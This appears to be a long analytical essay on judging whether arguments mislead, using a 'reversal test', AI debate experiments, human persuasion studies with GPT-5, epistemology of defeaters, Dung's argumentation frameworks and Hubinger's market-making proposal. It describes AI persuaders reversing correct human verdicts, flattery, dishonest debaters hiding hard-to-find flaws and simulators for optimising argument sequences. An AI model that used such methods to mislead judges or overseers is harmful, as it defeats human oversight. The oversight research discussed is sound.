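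*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, June 2026) reports how people's views changed during a conversation. Each of 255 Americans recruited online had one conversation, in most cases with GPT-5. They first rated their agreement with a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side. In the standard version, it sent four messages, and the person rated the statement again after each one.

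Moore and colleagues sorted 84 of these series of ratings into two groups by their shape. In one group, 44 people ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side, and in the other, 40 people ended about 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early on and then partly drifted back, whereas Adeimantus described people drifting a little at each step. The sample is small, and Moore and colleagues warn that asking the same question after every message may change how people answer. They also didn't vary the order of the arguments, so their results can't show how much of the change came from the sequence.

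Moore and colleagues also built a model of a person being persuaded. It represents a person's opinion on a statement as a network of linked beliefs, between three and four of them on average. On social media, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. Each time a persuader sends a message, the program works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and decides which beliefs each claim bears on.
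2. Each claim raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, by an amount that depends on its relevance and on how the simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority. The probability of the main statement changes with them.
3. A language model writes the simulated person's reply.

The conversations with GPT-5 involved real people, but the evidence that the simulation behaves like them is limited. An AI judge rated how human 50 simulated conversations seemed, giving them 81 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary language models playing the same part. That measures whether the simulation looks human to another AI model. A more direct test compared the simulation's predictions with changes of belief in real people who started with similar beliefs, but it covered only 76 people and one statement. The simulation's average error was 0.143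 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary models' errors were 0.145, a difference so small that Moore and colleagues call the test a pilot. A persuader could use such a simulation to search for the most effective sequence of arguments, but nobody has yet shown that a sequence found this way works on people.

### Testing each step and testing the whole path

The reversal test is easiest to apply one step at a time. After each of the persuader's steps x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, a critic replies, and the step counts as misleading if

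V(x₁, …, xᵢ, c) ≠ V(x₁, …, xᵢ),

where V is now the judge's verdict on the question that step i raises. Every step can pass this test even though the path as a whole leads to a false conclusion.

Suppose a friend builds the case against Mrs Pell from seven claims, such as that the thief used a key and that the thief knew where the will was. She is guilty only if all seven are true. Each claim is 90% likely to be true, given that the earlier ones are. The reader accepts the first claim, treats it as settled and goes on to the next. A critic who challenges any one claim should fail to reverse the reader's verdict on it, because that claim is very probably true. But the probability that all seven are true is

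0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

so Mrs Pell is probably innocent. After six claims the figure was still 53%. The reader ignored a small doubt at each step, and by the seventh the doubts outweighed the case.

In this example, a critic could expose the mistake by replying to the whole argument and multiplying the probabilities. The rules must let her revisit earlier steps, and the judge must be willing to reopen settled questions. If the foot-in-the-door effect extends to beliefs, some judges will be reluctant to reopen those questions, and a bad argument will pass because the judge doesn't want to contradict herself.

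Even a reply to the whole path may not help with the moral dilemmas. A person who rates Switch as slightly bad after reading Push has made no obvious error for a critic to point out, and she can't know how she would have rated it if it had come first. As with speaking order in a debate, the effect shows up only when different judges get the same material in different orders. Longer arguments have too many possible orders to test them all, since even seven steps can be arranged in 5,040 ways.

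When preferences are circular, the critic has to raise a comparison that the persuader left out. A judge who chose Edwin over Mrs Pell and then the gardener over Edwin has never compared the gardener with Mrs Pell. When the critic asks her to, she picks Mrs Pell. But a missing comparison would have reversed the verdict whichever suspect the persuader had led her to, even if that suspect was guilty.

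## If a skilled arguer can reverse any verdict, does the test mark every argument as adversarial?

When a judge's preferences are circular, a critic can reverse her verdict whichever suspect she chose, including the guilty one. The objection to the reversal test is that a good enough critic can reverse any verdict, even when the judge's preferences aren't circular, so a reversal shows only that the critic was good. Whether that is true depends largely on which critic we mean.

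### The objection as a list of premises

Written out, the objection looks like this:

1. An argument is adversarial if a competent critic's reply would reverse the verdict it produced.
2. A competent critic is a highly skilled arguer.
3. A highly skilled arguer can reverse any verdict, right or wrong.
4. So every argument is adversarial.

The opening premise, the reversal test, can be doubted even as a definition. An adversarial argument exploits a weakness in the judge, and people can use such arguments for the right answer. In one conversation that Jones and colleagues recorded, a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to persuade a participant of the correct answer. A critic who pointed out the mistake might have reversed a right verdict, and the test would have correctly marked the argument as bad. But most people who use the test want to know whether to trust the verdict, so for them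 the reversal of a right verdict is a false alarm, however poor the argument behind it.

The premise that competent critics are highly skilled arguers mixes two abilities, finding flaws and winning people over. The friend who found the locksmith's entry only needed to read the page carefully, while the friend who explained it away by mentioning Mrs Pell's errands needed a talent for finding true facts that make sound evidence look weak. Someone could be good at finding flaws and poor at winning people over, though both probably come with knowing the case and the listener well. Some of what reverses verdicts has nothing to do with finding flaws. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the other person was the strategy most closely associated with success, and arguers on either side can use flattery.

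In what researchers have measured, skilled arguers don't reverse every verdict. Even GPT-5 reversed only 63% of confident right verdicts. But the claim is about what a skilled arguer *can* do, while the test depends on whether a competent critic's reply *would* reverse the verdict. A good darts player can hit the bullseye with any throw, but most of her throws would miss. Unless "can" and "would" mean the same thing here, it doesn't follow that the test marks every argument as adversarial. There are at least three ways to make them match.

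### Some possible critic, the best available critic or a typical critic

The strictest version of the test counts an argument as adversarial if *some possible critic* could reverse the verdict, or in symbols, if

∃c V(x, c) ≠ V(x).

The objection is very hard to answer because new replies can make a passing argument fail the test but can't make a failing one pass. The number of arguments marked as adversarial can therefore only grow as critics improve, and it grows quickly. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of reversing a particular verdict, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n replies would reverse it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten replies, 92% for fifty and 99.4% for a hundred. Real replies aren't independent, since a judge who resists one will probably resist others like it, so the chance would rise more slowly than this, but a critic has far more than a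 hundred possible replies.

An argument that passed this version of the test would count as a winning argument under Irving and colleagues' formula, but nobody has shown that such arguments exist for human judges.

The critic's reply c is also an argument, so it too is adversarial if some further reply d reverses the verdict it produced, that is, if V(x, c, d) ≠ V(x, c). In the detective story, the order book reverses the case against Mrs Pell, and the remark about her errands reverses the case against Edwin. Both cases count as adversarial, although either Mrs Pell or Edwin is the thief. A judge could let the replies continue until nobody has anything to add, but that has its own difficulties.

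A more practical version of the test uses the *best available critic*. Debate, as Irving and colleagues imagine it, would produce such critics systematically by training two AI systems against each other to win over a human judge. Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate's design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. This suggests asking whether the answer that the best critic can make most persuasive in the reversal test is the true one. If it is, she will reverse wrong verdicts and fail to reverse right ones however skilled she becomes, but otherwise her skill makes the test worse.

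The evidence comes mostly from AI judges and is mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters who argued for the correct answer had an advantage, which increased as the debaters became more persuasive. But when consultants with no opponent became stronger, the judges became less accurate. The critic in a reversal test is between these two cases, because she has to overcome an opponent's argument but nobody answers her reply. If human judges behave similarly, greater skill could make her reversals less reliable.

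If the test uses the best available critic, the same argument before the same judge can also pass this year and fail next year because a better critic has appeared. Even the best critic may be unable to expose a bad argument. *Debate update* describes debates between humans, with human judges, in which a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The researchers had no fix for this. Such an argument could pass the test against any critic. A critic could also use one to attack a sound argument and reverse a correct verdict, and nobody could show where she went wrong.

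The remaining version uses a *typical critic*. An argument counts as adversarial if a competent critic picked at random would probably reverse the verdict. This is the version experiments can measure, by having many critics reply to many verdicts. On this reading, the premise that a skilled arguer can reverse any verdict becomes the claim that typical critics reverse right verdicts as often as wrong ones.

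### What a reversal is worth

Suppose judges give 100 verdicts, 70 right and 30 wrong, and nobody knows which are which. A critic then replies to each one.

If 70 of 100 verdicts are right and critics reverse 60% of both the right and the wrong ones, they reverse 42 right verdicts and 18 wrong ones. Wrong verdicts make up 30% of those reversed, the same share as before anyone replied, so a reversal is no evidence that a verdict was wrong. If critics reverse 60% of the wrong verdicts but only 20% of the right ones, they reverse 18 wrong and 14 right, so 56% of the reversed verdicts were wrong.

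| Wrong verdicts reversed | Right verdicts reversed | Share of reversed verdicts that were wrong | Share of surviving verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 30% (18 of 60) | 30% (12 of 40) |
| 60% | 20% | 56% (18 of 32) | 18% (12 of 68) |
| 40% | 60% | 22% (12 of 54) | 39% (18 of 46) |

In the last row, right verdicts are easier to reverse than wrong ones, so a reversal is a reason to trust the original verdict slightly more. The test is informative whenever the two reversal rates differ, but interpreting the result requires knowing which rate is higher.

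Bayes' rule gives the general result. If critics reverse a share w of wrong verdicts and a share r of right ones, then

odds that a reversed verdict was wrong = odds before the reply × w/r.

In the example, the odds before the reply are 30 to 70. A ratio of 3 (60% divided by 20%) makes them 90 to 70, which is the 56% in the table. A reversed verdict is more likely wrong than right only if the ratio is greater than 70/30, or about 2.3.

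None of the rates from the earlier experiments is quite that favourable. If 30% of verdicts were initially wrong, GPT-5's reversal rates in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues (78% of wrong verdicts and 63% of right ones) would mean that 35% of the reversed verdicts had been wrong. The figure would be 46% for their human advisers (65% and 33%) and 48% for the three groups who read debates in the experiments by Carro and colleagues (35% and 16%). The people and the questions differed, so these figures are only illustrations. In each case a reversal should have made the judge more doubtful, but the original verdict would still have been more likely right than wrong.

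So a judge shouldn't automatically adopt the new verdict. Suppose 70 of her 100 initial verdicts are right. If a skilled arguer can reverse 60% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones, adopting every reversal loses her 42 right verdicts and gains her 18, leaving 46. If the arguer can reverse 60% of the wrong verdicts but only 20% of the right ones, she ends up with 74.

The objection gets stronger as critics get better at reversing right verdicts, because no reversal rate can exceed 100%. A critic who reverses 80% of right verdicts can be at most 1.25 times as successful with wrong ones. If 30 of 100 verdicts are wrong and she reverses all 30, she also reverses 56 right ones, so only 35% of the verdicts she reverses were wrong.

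But when reversals become common, the few verdicts that survive can be more informative. Suppose 30 of 100 verdicts are wrong, and critics reverse 98% of the wrong verdicts and 90% of the right ones. About 32% of the reversed verdicts were wrong, hardly more than the original 30%. Fewer than 8 verdicts survive, but 92% of those are right. This works only if right verdicts are still harder to reverse than wrong ones. If critics can reverse every verdict, none survive and the objection is correct.

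### Can the test require an honest critic?

An obvious way to separate the two rates is to allow only honest critics. This runs into trouble over what "honest" means.

Defining an honest critic as one who argues only for the right answer makes the test for misleading arguments circular. Such a critic would never try to overturn a right verdict, so any verdict she reversed would have been wrong. But choosing her requires knowing which answer is right, and anyone who knows that doesn't need the test.

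An honest critic could instead be defined as one who argues only for what she believes. This fits a widely accepted definition of lying, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes as saying something one doesn't believe so that someone else will believe it. One can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, but an honest critic may be mistaken. Suppose she is right 90% of the time, whether or not the judge is, and always persuades the judge when they disagree. She then reverses 27 of the 30 wrong verdicts and 7 of the 70 right ones, so 79% of the reversed verdicts were wrong. This benefit depends entirely on her accuracy, and the judge could have got it just by asking for her opinion.

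Someone would again need an answer key to find out that she is right 90% of the time. Her record on questions with known answers would help, but she may be less accurate or less honest on questions nobody can check.

A judge also cannot reliably recognise sincerity from the arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs, and presents this as evidence that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But the models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they argued against their beliefs. Their beliefs could also be false. If people are similar, a critic who sincerely believes something false will have the same advantage as one who is right.

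Another possibility is to require that the critic not mislead, whatever she believes. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They admit that there may be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The remark about Mrs Pell's errands uses facts selectively. Mrs Pell does place orders in the family's names, and the reader is better informed for knowing it. But whether the remark misleads depends on whether Edwin collected the key himself, which is what the reader is trying to work out.

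### When false arguments convince as well as true ones

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes being convinced one way and then the other, an experience that none of Carneades' listeners left a record of. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so stupid. When he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals, he felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and the cycle continued for several more rounds.

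Alexander escaped by reading other fringe authors. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology think.

In effect, he estimated one of the two rates without an answer key. If five incompatible theories each convince a reader, at least four of them are false. He doesn't know which theory is true, if any is, but he knows that false arguments on this subject nearly always convince him. True arguments can't convince him much more often, so the ratio of the two rates must be close to 1.

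Alexander concludes that if he knows false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should keep his prior, the view he had before hearing the argument. The example of 100 verdicts supports this. A judge who sticks to her prior keeps her 70 right answers, while one who gives in to every successful critic ends up with 46.

How well the rule works depends on how accurate the judge's starting views are. If she starts with 30 right answers instead of 70, ignoring every critic leaves her with 30, while giving in to critics who reverse 60% of her answers, right and wrong alike, leaves her with 54. Alexander acknowledges this problem. He points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, and that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. For himself, he limits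 the rule to fields he knows little about where the arguments are notoriously deceptive, though he thinks less educated people should use it more widely.

TimS, a reader of the LessWrong post *Epistemic learned helplessness*, which discusses the essay, agreed that false arguments sound as convincing as true ones but said this only restates one's ignorance of a topic. He thought people should learn to tell good arguments from bad. Another reader replied that most people, in most fields, shouldn't trust their ability to do so. Both can be right, because the reversal rates depend on the judge and the subject. A judge who learns more about Near Eastern history may become harder to fool about it, or may only think she has.

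Another reader wrote that understanding an argument is very different from being unable to counter it, and that people who accept arguments merely because they can't counter them open themselves to all kinds of manipulation. A judge could follow this by changing her verdict only when she understands the reply. But each book seemed obviously correct to Alexander as he read it, so he probably thought he understood it.

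A third group of comments concerned how arguments reach people. People who hold an unpopular view for bad reasons often drop it, so the surviving arguments for unpopular views tend to look good. People who hold the standard view rarely study the evidence for it. One commenter said he would have a good chance of losing an argument to someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking, because he has never looked up the case for plate tectonics. So in everyday life, critics of correct verdicts may be better prepared than the people defending them.

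The critic's reasons for speaking also matter. If she was hired to attack every verdict, the fact that she replied is no evidence that the judge was wrong. If she speaks only when she thinks the judge has made a mistake, her decision to speak is evidence of a mistake, and that evidence is stronger the more reliable her judgement is.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

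Alexander advises ignoring some arguments because one can't evaluate them. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that a person can *know* that an argument is misleading, meaning that its conclusion is false, even if she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. He calls such an argument *apparently flawless*.

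Some cases are uncontroversial. Someone who sees a trick proof that 1 = 0 knows it is wrong before she notices the step that divides by zero. Most people can't say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, but they know that things move. In another of Fantl's cases, a murderer learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He has no idea how they got there, but he knows he did it. Edwin is in the same position when he hears the case against Mrs Pell.

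Fantl thinks the same can hold for controversial questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Clever people have reasons to build arguments against almost any controversial truth, and they often use methods that a layperson can't assess. She should therefore expect to meet arguments she can't fault even against true claims, so meeting one is only weak evidence that a claim is false. Similarly, one head in a single toss is hardly any evidence that a coin is weighted toward heads, while a thousand heads in a row is very strong evidence.

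He puts this in terms of Bayes' rule. Let M mean that the argument is misleading and AF that it is apparently flawless. Then

P(M | AF) = P(AF | M) × P(M) / P(AF).

If misleading arguments look flawless as often as sound ones do, then P(AF | M) equals P(AF), so P(M | AF) = P(M). The person is exactly as sure as before that the argument is misleading. Likewise, when critics reverse right and wrong verdicts equally often, a reversal is no evidence of whether the original verdict was right. A small difference between the rates barely changes the confidence of someone who starts out sure. Suppose she is 95% sure that an argument is misleading, and misleading arguments look flawless to her 60% of the time and sound ones 75% of the time. After finding no flaw, she should still be about 94% sure.

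Oddly, knowing less about a subject can therefore help someone keep the knowledge she has. An amateur who can't find a flaw in a statistical argument has learned little, because she would probably miss a flaw even if there were one, whereas a statistician who can't find one has reason to worry that the argument is right. Fantl's critics have focused on this point and on what it would permit.

The most general worry is the dogmatism paradox, which philosophers usually credit to Saul Kripke. If I know that Tom stole the book, I know that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, so apparently I may ignore all of it. The standard answer, from Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can destroy my knowledge that Tom stole the book, and then I no longer know that the evidence is misleading. Fantl accepts that surprising evidence can do this but argues that unsurprising evidence often can't.

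One could also ask why the amateur should distrust only her opponent's argument, when she might be equally bad at assessing her own. Fantl answers that people can be competent with one kind of evidence and incompetent with another. Someone may have good ordinary reasons for a belief while the case against it depends on statistics she has never studied. This answer works for Edwin, who remembers taking the will, but it doesn't help the judge in a typical reversal test, because the two arguments usually rest on the same kind of evidence. The reader of the detective story is no better at assessing who kept the key than at assessing the locksmith's order book, so she has no reason to set one aside and trust the other.

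Fantl discusses a counterexample to his own principle. A surgeon tells you that your wrist is broken. Later, on another doctor's desk, you see your X-ray with a note saying "No visible fracture", and you can't see one either. You know nothing about reading X-rays, so the principle seems to let you ignore this evidence. Fantl agrees that this is the wrong result, and that you should become too unsure to know that the wrist is broken. A plausible explanation is that the note is a doctor's opinion, which an amateur can weigh as easily as the surgeon's.

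In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), Fantl replies to the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, who thinks an amateur should become less confident, as an expert would after failing to find a flaw in an argument. Fantl answers that an amateur who still knows the conclusion is false can presume that an expert would find the flaw. If she learns that experts have tried and failed, she may lose that knowledge.

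Fantl's principle applies only to people who know they are right, and he says his book offers little help in telling when that is. He compares the principle to the rule that if a gun is empty, it is safe to shoot. The rule is true, but someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty can kill a person by following it. A reader who has wrongly concluded that Mrs Pell took the will could use Fantl's principle to dismiss the order book, and would feel just as justified as a reader who was right. Judges use the reversal test because they don't know whether they are right, so Fantl's principle doesn't help them.

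### Judges who never change their minds

If a judge follows Alexander or Fantl on every subject, no reply moves her and every argument passes the test. In the example of 100 verdicts, all 100 survive and 30 are wrong, the same share as before, so the test is as uninformative as it is with a judge who gives in to everyone.

A judge can listen to a counterargument and still be stubborn. Fantl points out that people evaluate counterarguments in ways that protect their existing beliefs, so they find imaginary flaws in sound arguments as well as real flaws in misleading ones. A judge who tells the critic exactly what is wrong with the reply may therefore be no better informed than one who gives no reason. Jones and colleagues found that the people best able to resist persuasion scored high on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much a person enjoys thinking hard. That is encouraging if they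 resisted false arguments in particular, but if they also resisted true ones, their errors would survive the test too.

A judge who always gives in or never does is easy to spot, because nearly all or nearly none of her verdicts reverse. For judges in between, the number of reversals doesn't show whether a reversal is evidence that the verdict was wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 verdicts are wrong. Critics who reverse 60% of right and wrong verdicts alike produce 60 reversals, none of which is evidence of a mistake. Critics who reverse all 30 wrong verdicts and 30 of the 70 right ones also produce 60, but half of the verdicts they reverse were wrong. Telling these cases apart requires testing the critics on questions whose answers are already known.

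## Does it help to ask which verdict survives all further argument?

The reversal test makes some mistakes because it stops after one reply. In the detective story, the remark about Mrs Pell's errands turns the reader against a sound argument, and nobody gets to answer it. One repair is to ask which verdict the judge would hold after hearing every reply, every answer to those replies, and so on until nobody had anything to add. A reversal along the way would not count against an argument, because a later answer might undo it.

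Philosophers worked out much of this idea while trying to say what knowledge is.

### Mrs Grabit's testimony

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that this isn't enough. Someone might have good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infer that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Jones has no Ford but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, the inferred belief is justified but true only by luck.

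Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson tried to exclude such luck in 1969. Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson’s “Knowledge”*, sets out their definitions. A belief that rests on other beliefs is knowledge if it is true, some statement p completely justifies the person in holding it, and no other statement defeats that justification. In their first attempt, a statement q *defeats* the justification that p gives for a belief h if

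- q is true, and
- p and q together do not completely justify believing h.

This is close to the reversal test, with a true statement in place of the critic's reply. Lehrer and Paxson saw that it excludes too much. In their example, a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. It is true that she said this, and anyone who heard it would have reason to doubt that Tom was the thief. But Mrs Grabit is a compulsive liar, and John doesn't exist. Most people would say the professor knew that Tom took the book.

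Philosophers call Mrs Grabit's statement a *misleading defeater*, because it undermines the professor's belief by suggesting something false, such as that Tom has a twin. A critic could truthfully tell the professor what Mrs Grabit had said, and this would probably reverse his verdict. The reversal test would then count what he saw as misleading evidence.

Lehrer and Paxson's solution was to add the condition that a true statement defeats a justification only if the person was completely justified in believing that statement *false*. The professor had no view about what Mrs Grabit might have said, so her testimony doesn't count. In another of their cases, the professor believes that someone in his class owns a Ford because he has good evidence that a Mr Nogot does. Mr Nogot doesn't own one. The professor was justified in believing that he did, so this fact does defeat the justification, even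 if another student has a Ford.

The new condition needed a further requirement. Suppose the professor wrongly but justifiably believes that he was born in Miami. The statement "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said it was John" is true, he was justified in believing it false, and it casts doubt on Tom's guilt, so Mrs Grabit's testimony would count after all. Lehrer and Paxson therefore required that if any logical consequence of the statement also undermines the justification, the person must have been justified in believing that consequence false too. The professor was not justified in believing the part about Mrs Grabit false, so the combined statement no longer defeats his justification.

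The revised definition can separate the two cases in the detective story that the reversal test confuses. The reader who blamed Mrs Pell did so because she kept the only key, which gave the reader reason to believe that no copy existed. The locksmith's entry shows that this belief was false, so it defeats the argument. The reader who blamed Edwin may have had no opinion about who places the family's orders, in which case the remark about errands defeats nothing. But if she assumed that the name in an order book is that of the person who placed the order, her assumption was false, and the remark counts against her argument. So whether an argument is defeated depends on what the reader took for granted, which she may be unable to say.

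### Answering the answer

The philosopher John Pollock, who worked on the problem from the 1960s, relied on the fact that a defeater can itself be defeated. In an example from *Defeasible Reasoning*, a person who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark removes the reason for believing Herbert, so the original conclusion is reasonable again.

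Pollock distinguishes two ways of attacking an argument. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, a black swan or Herbert's testimony rebuts it. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Simon undercuts Herbert's testimony by calling him an incompetent ornithologist, but this gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident.

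In the detective story, the remark that Mrs Pell places the family's orders only undercuts the case against Edwin. It removes a reason to suspect him without giving a new reason to suspect her, so a reader with no other evidence should go from "Edwin" to "I don't know". A reader who goes all the way to "Mrs Pell" must be relying on something else, such as the fact that Mrs Pell keeps the household's key, or have made a mistake.

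The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* calls the further fact that Mrs Grabit lies a *defeater-defeater*. It restores the professor's justification even though the critic was right that Mrs Grabit told that story. On one account, a genuine defeater is one that no further evidence would defeat, and a misleading defeater is one that some further evidence would.

The same article distinguishes defeaters that are simply true statements from defeaters in a person's mind. Before the professor hears about Mrs Grabit, his belief is reasonable. If he hears her story but not that she is a liar, he should give the belief up. If he then learns that she is a liar, he should take it back. He reasons well at every point, but after hearing only her story he gives up a true belief, and the reversal test would stop there.

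Philosophers disagree about which unheard statements matter. In an example from Gilbert Harman, Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Before she reads it, his supporters falsely announce on television that the bullet killed someone else. Jill misses the broadcast. Harman thinks she doesn't know that the leader is dead, and some philosophers explain this by saying that a misleading statement counts against her if most of her society believes it. Others say it counts if it is within easy reach, like an unopened letter on her desk. On those views, a lie can deprive someone of knowledge if it spreads widely enough, even though it can be rebutted.

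Pollock's own standard has no such limits. According to an appendix in the Gifford Lectures archive, he calls a person objectively justified if she has an argument for her belief that is "ultimately undefeated relative to the set of all truths". Mrs Grabit's lies don't undermine justification on this standard, because the set also contains the truth about her. But in the detective story the set includes "Edwin took the will", so anyone who could consult it would not need to weigh arguments.

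### Verdicts that last

The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a related idea, *superassertibility*, as an account of truth in some areas of discussion. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, explains that a statement is superassertible, roughly, if some available state of information supports it and every achievable enlargement of that information does too.

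This can be written in terms of a judge's verdicts. Let s be the arguments that the judge has heard so far and t any further arguments. A verdict v survives if

∃s ∀t V(s, t) = v,

or in words, if there is something that people could tell the judge after which nothing else they said would make her give a different verdict. The formula has the same shape as the one Irving and colleagues used for a winning argument, but here s can include answers to critics as well as the opening case.

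It would be a serious problem if both verdicts could survive, but there is a simple argument that they can't. Suppose that after hearing s₁ the judge will say "Edwin" whatever comes next, and after hearing s₂ she will say "Mrs Pell" whatever comes next. If she hears both, she has to say "Edwin" because of s₁ and "Mrs Pell" because of s₂, which is impossible.

The argument assumes that hearing s₁ and then s₂ has the same effect as hearing them in the opposite order. This isn't always true of human judges. If an early argument makes a judge stop listening, or makes her loyal to whoever spoke first, then s₁ could permanently fix one verdict if heard first, and s₂ the other. Both verdicts would then survive in the sense of the formula.

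There is also no guarantee that either verdict survives. A judge who always agrees with the latest speaker never settles on a verdict, so neither "Edwin" nor "Mrs Pell" survives all further argument.

The repair also works only if the verdicts that survive are exactly the true ones. Wright tried to prove that, in suitable areas, a statement is superassertible if and only if it holds. In *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, Smith argues that the proof fails because one premise lacks proper support. Edwards objects, more practically, that many of our tests are not "sure fire", even under ideal conditions. A true statement might fail a good test by chance, and some enlargement of the evidence would then count against it. Edwards builds a revised version to allow for this, but then finds difficulties with statements about probability.

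### Working out which arguments stand

Pollock, and later researchers in artificial intelligence, wanted rules for computing which arguments survive a long exchange. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the simplest general version in 1995. His *argumentation framework* ignores the content of the arguments and consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. It can be drawn as dots joined by arrows.

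Dung says that a set S of arguments *defends* an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Start with the empty set and apply F again and again:

∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)), …

The first application gives the arguments that no argument attacks. The next adds the arguments they defend, and so on. In a framework with finitely many arguments, the set eventually stops growing, and the result is the *grounded extension*, which contains the arguments a cautious judge should accept.

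In the detective story, let three people speak in turn.

- x: Edwin did it, because the order book lists a copy of the key in his name.
- c: The entry is no evidence against Edwin, because Mrs Pell places the family's orders.
- d: Mrs Pell didn't place that one, because she was away at her sister's on the day of the order.

Here d attacks c, and c attacks x.

| Step | Accepted arguments | Reason |
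|---|---|---|
| Start | none | |
| 1 | d | Nobody attacks d |
| 2 | d, x | The only attack on x comes from c, and d attacks c |
| 3 | d, x | Nothing new to add |

The argument against Edwin stands. The reversal test would have stopped after c and counted x as misleading.

The result changes if a fourth speaker adds argument e, that the sister denies the visit. Nobody attacks e, so the judge accepts it in the first step. Because e attacks d, the judge then accepts c and rejects x. Each new attack in the chain switches x's status, so the last unanswered speaker decides what the judge accepts. The method reduces the advantage of speaking last only if no good replies remain. If the exchange ends because the critic's opponent ran out of time, the critic still wins.

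Arguments can also attack each other in a circle, so that there is no last speaker. Suppose the three people in the house each gave evidence about the night of the theft. Edwin says Mrs Pell was too drunk that night for anyone to rely on her evidence, Mrs Pell says the same of the gardener, and the gardener says it of Edwin. All three pieces of evidence are attacked, so F(∅) is empty and the method stops immediately with nothing accepted.

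Accepting any one of them leads to a contradiction. If we accept Edwin's evidence, we must reject Mrs Pell's. Nothing then undermines the gardener's, so we must accept it and reject Edwin's. An argument from outside can break the circle. If a doctor who saw Edwin that evening confirms that he was drunk, and nobody disputes it, then under this method we accept the doctor's evidence, reject Edwin's, and therefore accept Mrs Pell's.

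Pollock called this situation *collective defeat*. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) gives the example of two equally reliable friends, one of whom reports rain and the other sunshine. Some researchers thought a reasoner could choose one of the two reports at random. Pollock thought it irrational to form beliefs this way, though sometimes sensible to choose actions this way. It makes sense to pick randomly between two equally good picnic sites, since either is better than having no picnic. But a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases may do better to treat neither, if the wrong treatment would be dangerous.

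For the same reason, a judge facing a circle of arguments should withhold belief. But a method that accepts neither side doesn't help a judge who must give a verdict. Pollock's rule also spreads this uncertainty to other arguments. If someone attacks an argument with evidence from the circle, that argument can't be accepted either, even though the attack isn't accepted. Pollock later found that his rule mishandled more complicated cases and replaced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System* describes a version that labels arguments "defeated" or "undefeated" and can leave some of them without a label.

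Two features of these frameworks limit how much they help a human judge. First, Dung's arrows don't show how strong an attack is. A rebuttal works in both directions, so if someone argues that Mrs Pell must be guilty because she looked nervous, that argument and the one from the order book attack each other. The method accepts neither unless an outside argument breaks the tie. A critic can therefore prevent a verdict by offering a rival reason and keeping it from being defeated.

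The other problem is that a judge has to decide whether a reply really undermines an argument, and a skilled persuader tries to influence that decision. The method computes correctly from the attacks it receives, but those attacks depend on the judge's decisions.

### Predicting where the argument will end

Nobody can show a judge every possible argument. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed training an AI model to predict what the judge would think after seeing them all. The judge considers a yes-or-no question while one model, the *trader*, supplies arguments and another, the *market maker*, predicts the judge's final view.

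1. The market maker states p₁, the probability that it expects the person to give to "yes" at the end.
2. The trader sees the prediction and produces whatever argument will move it furthest, in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and states a new prediction, p₂, which is still a prediction of the person's final view.
4. The two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing.
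5. The person reads the whole exchange and gives her own probability, p*.

The trader's reward for its argument at step t is the distance it moved the prediction, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|. The market maker's penalty grows with the distance of each of its predictions from p*, so it does best to predict the final view from the start. After training, the developers keep the market maker and discard the trader.

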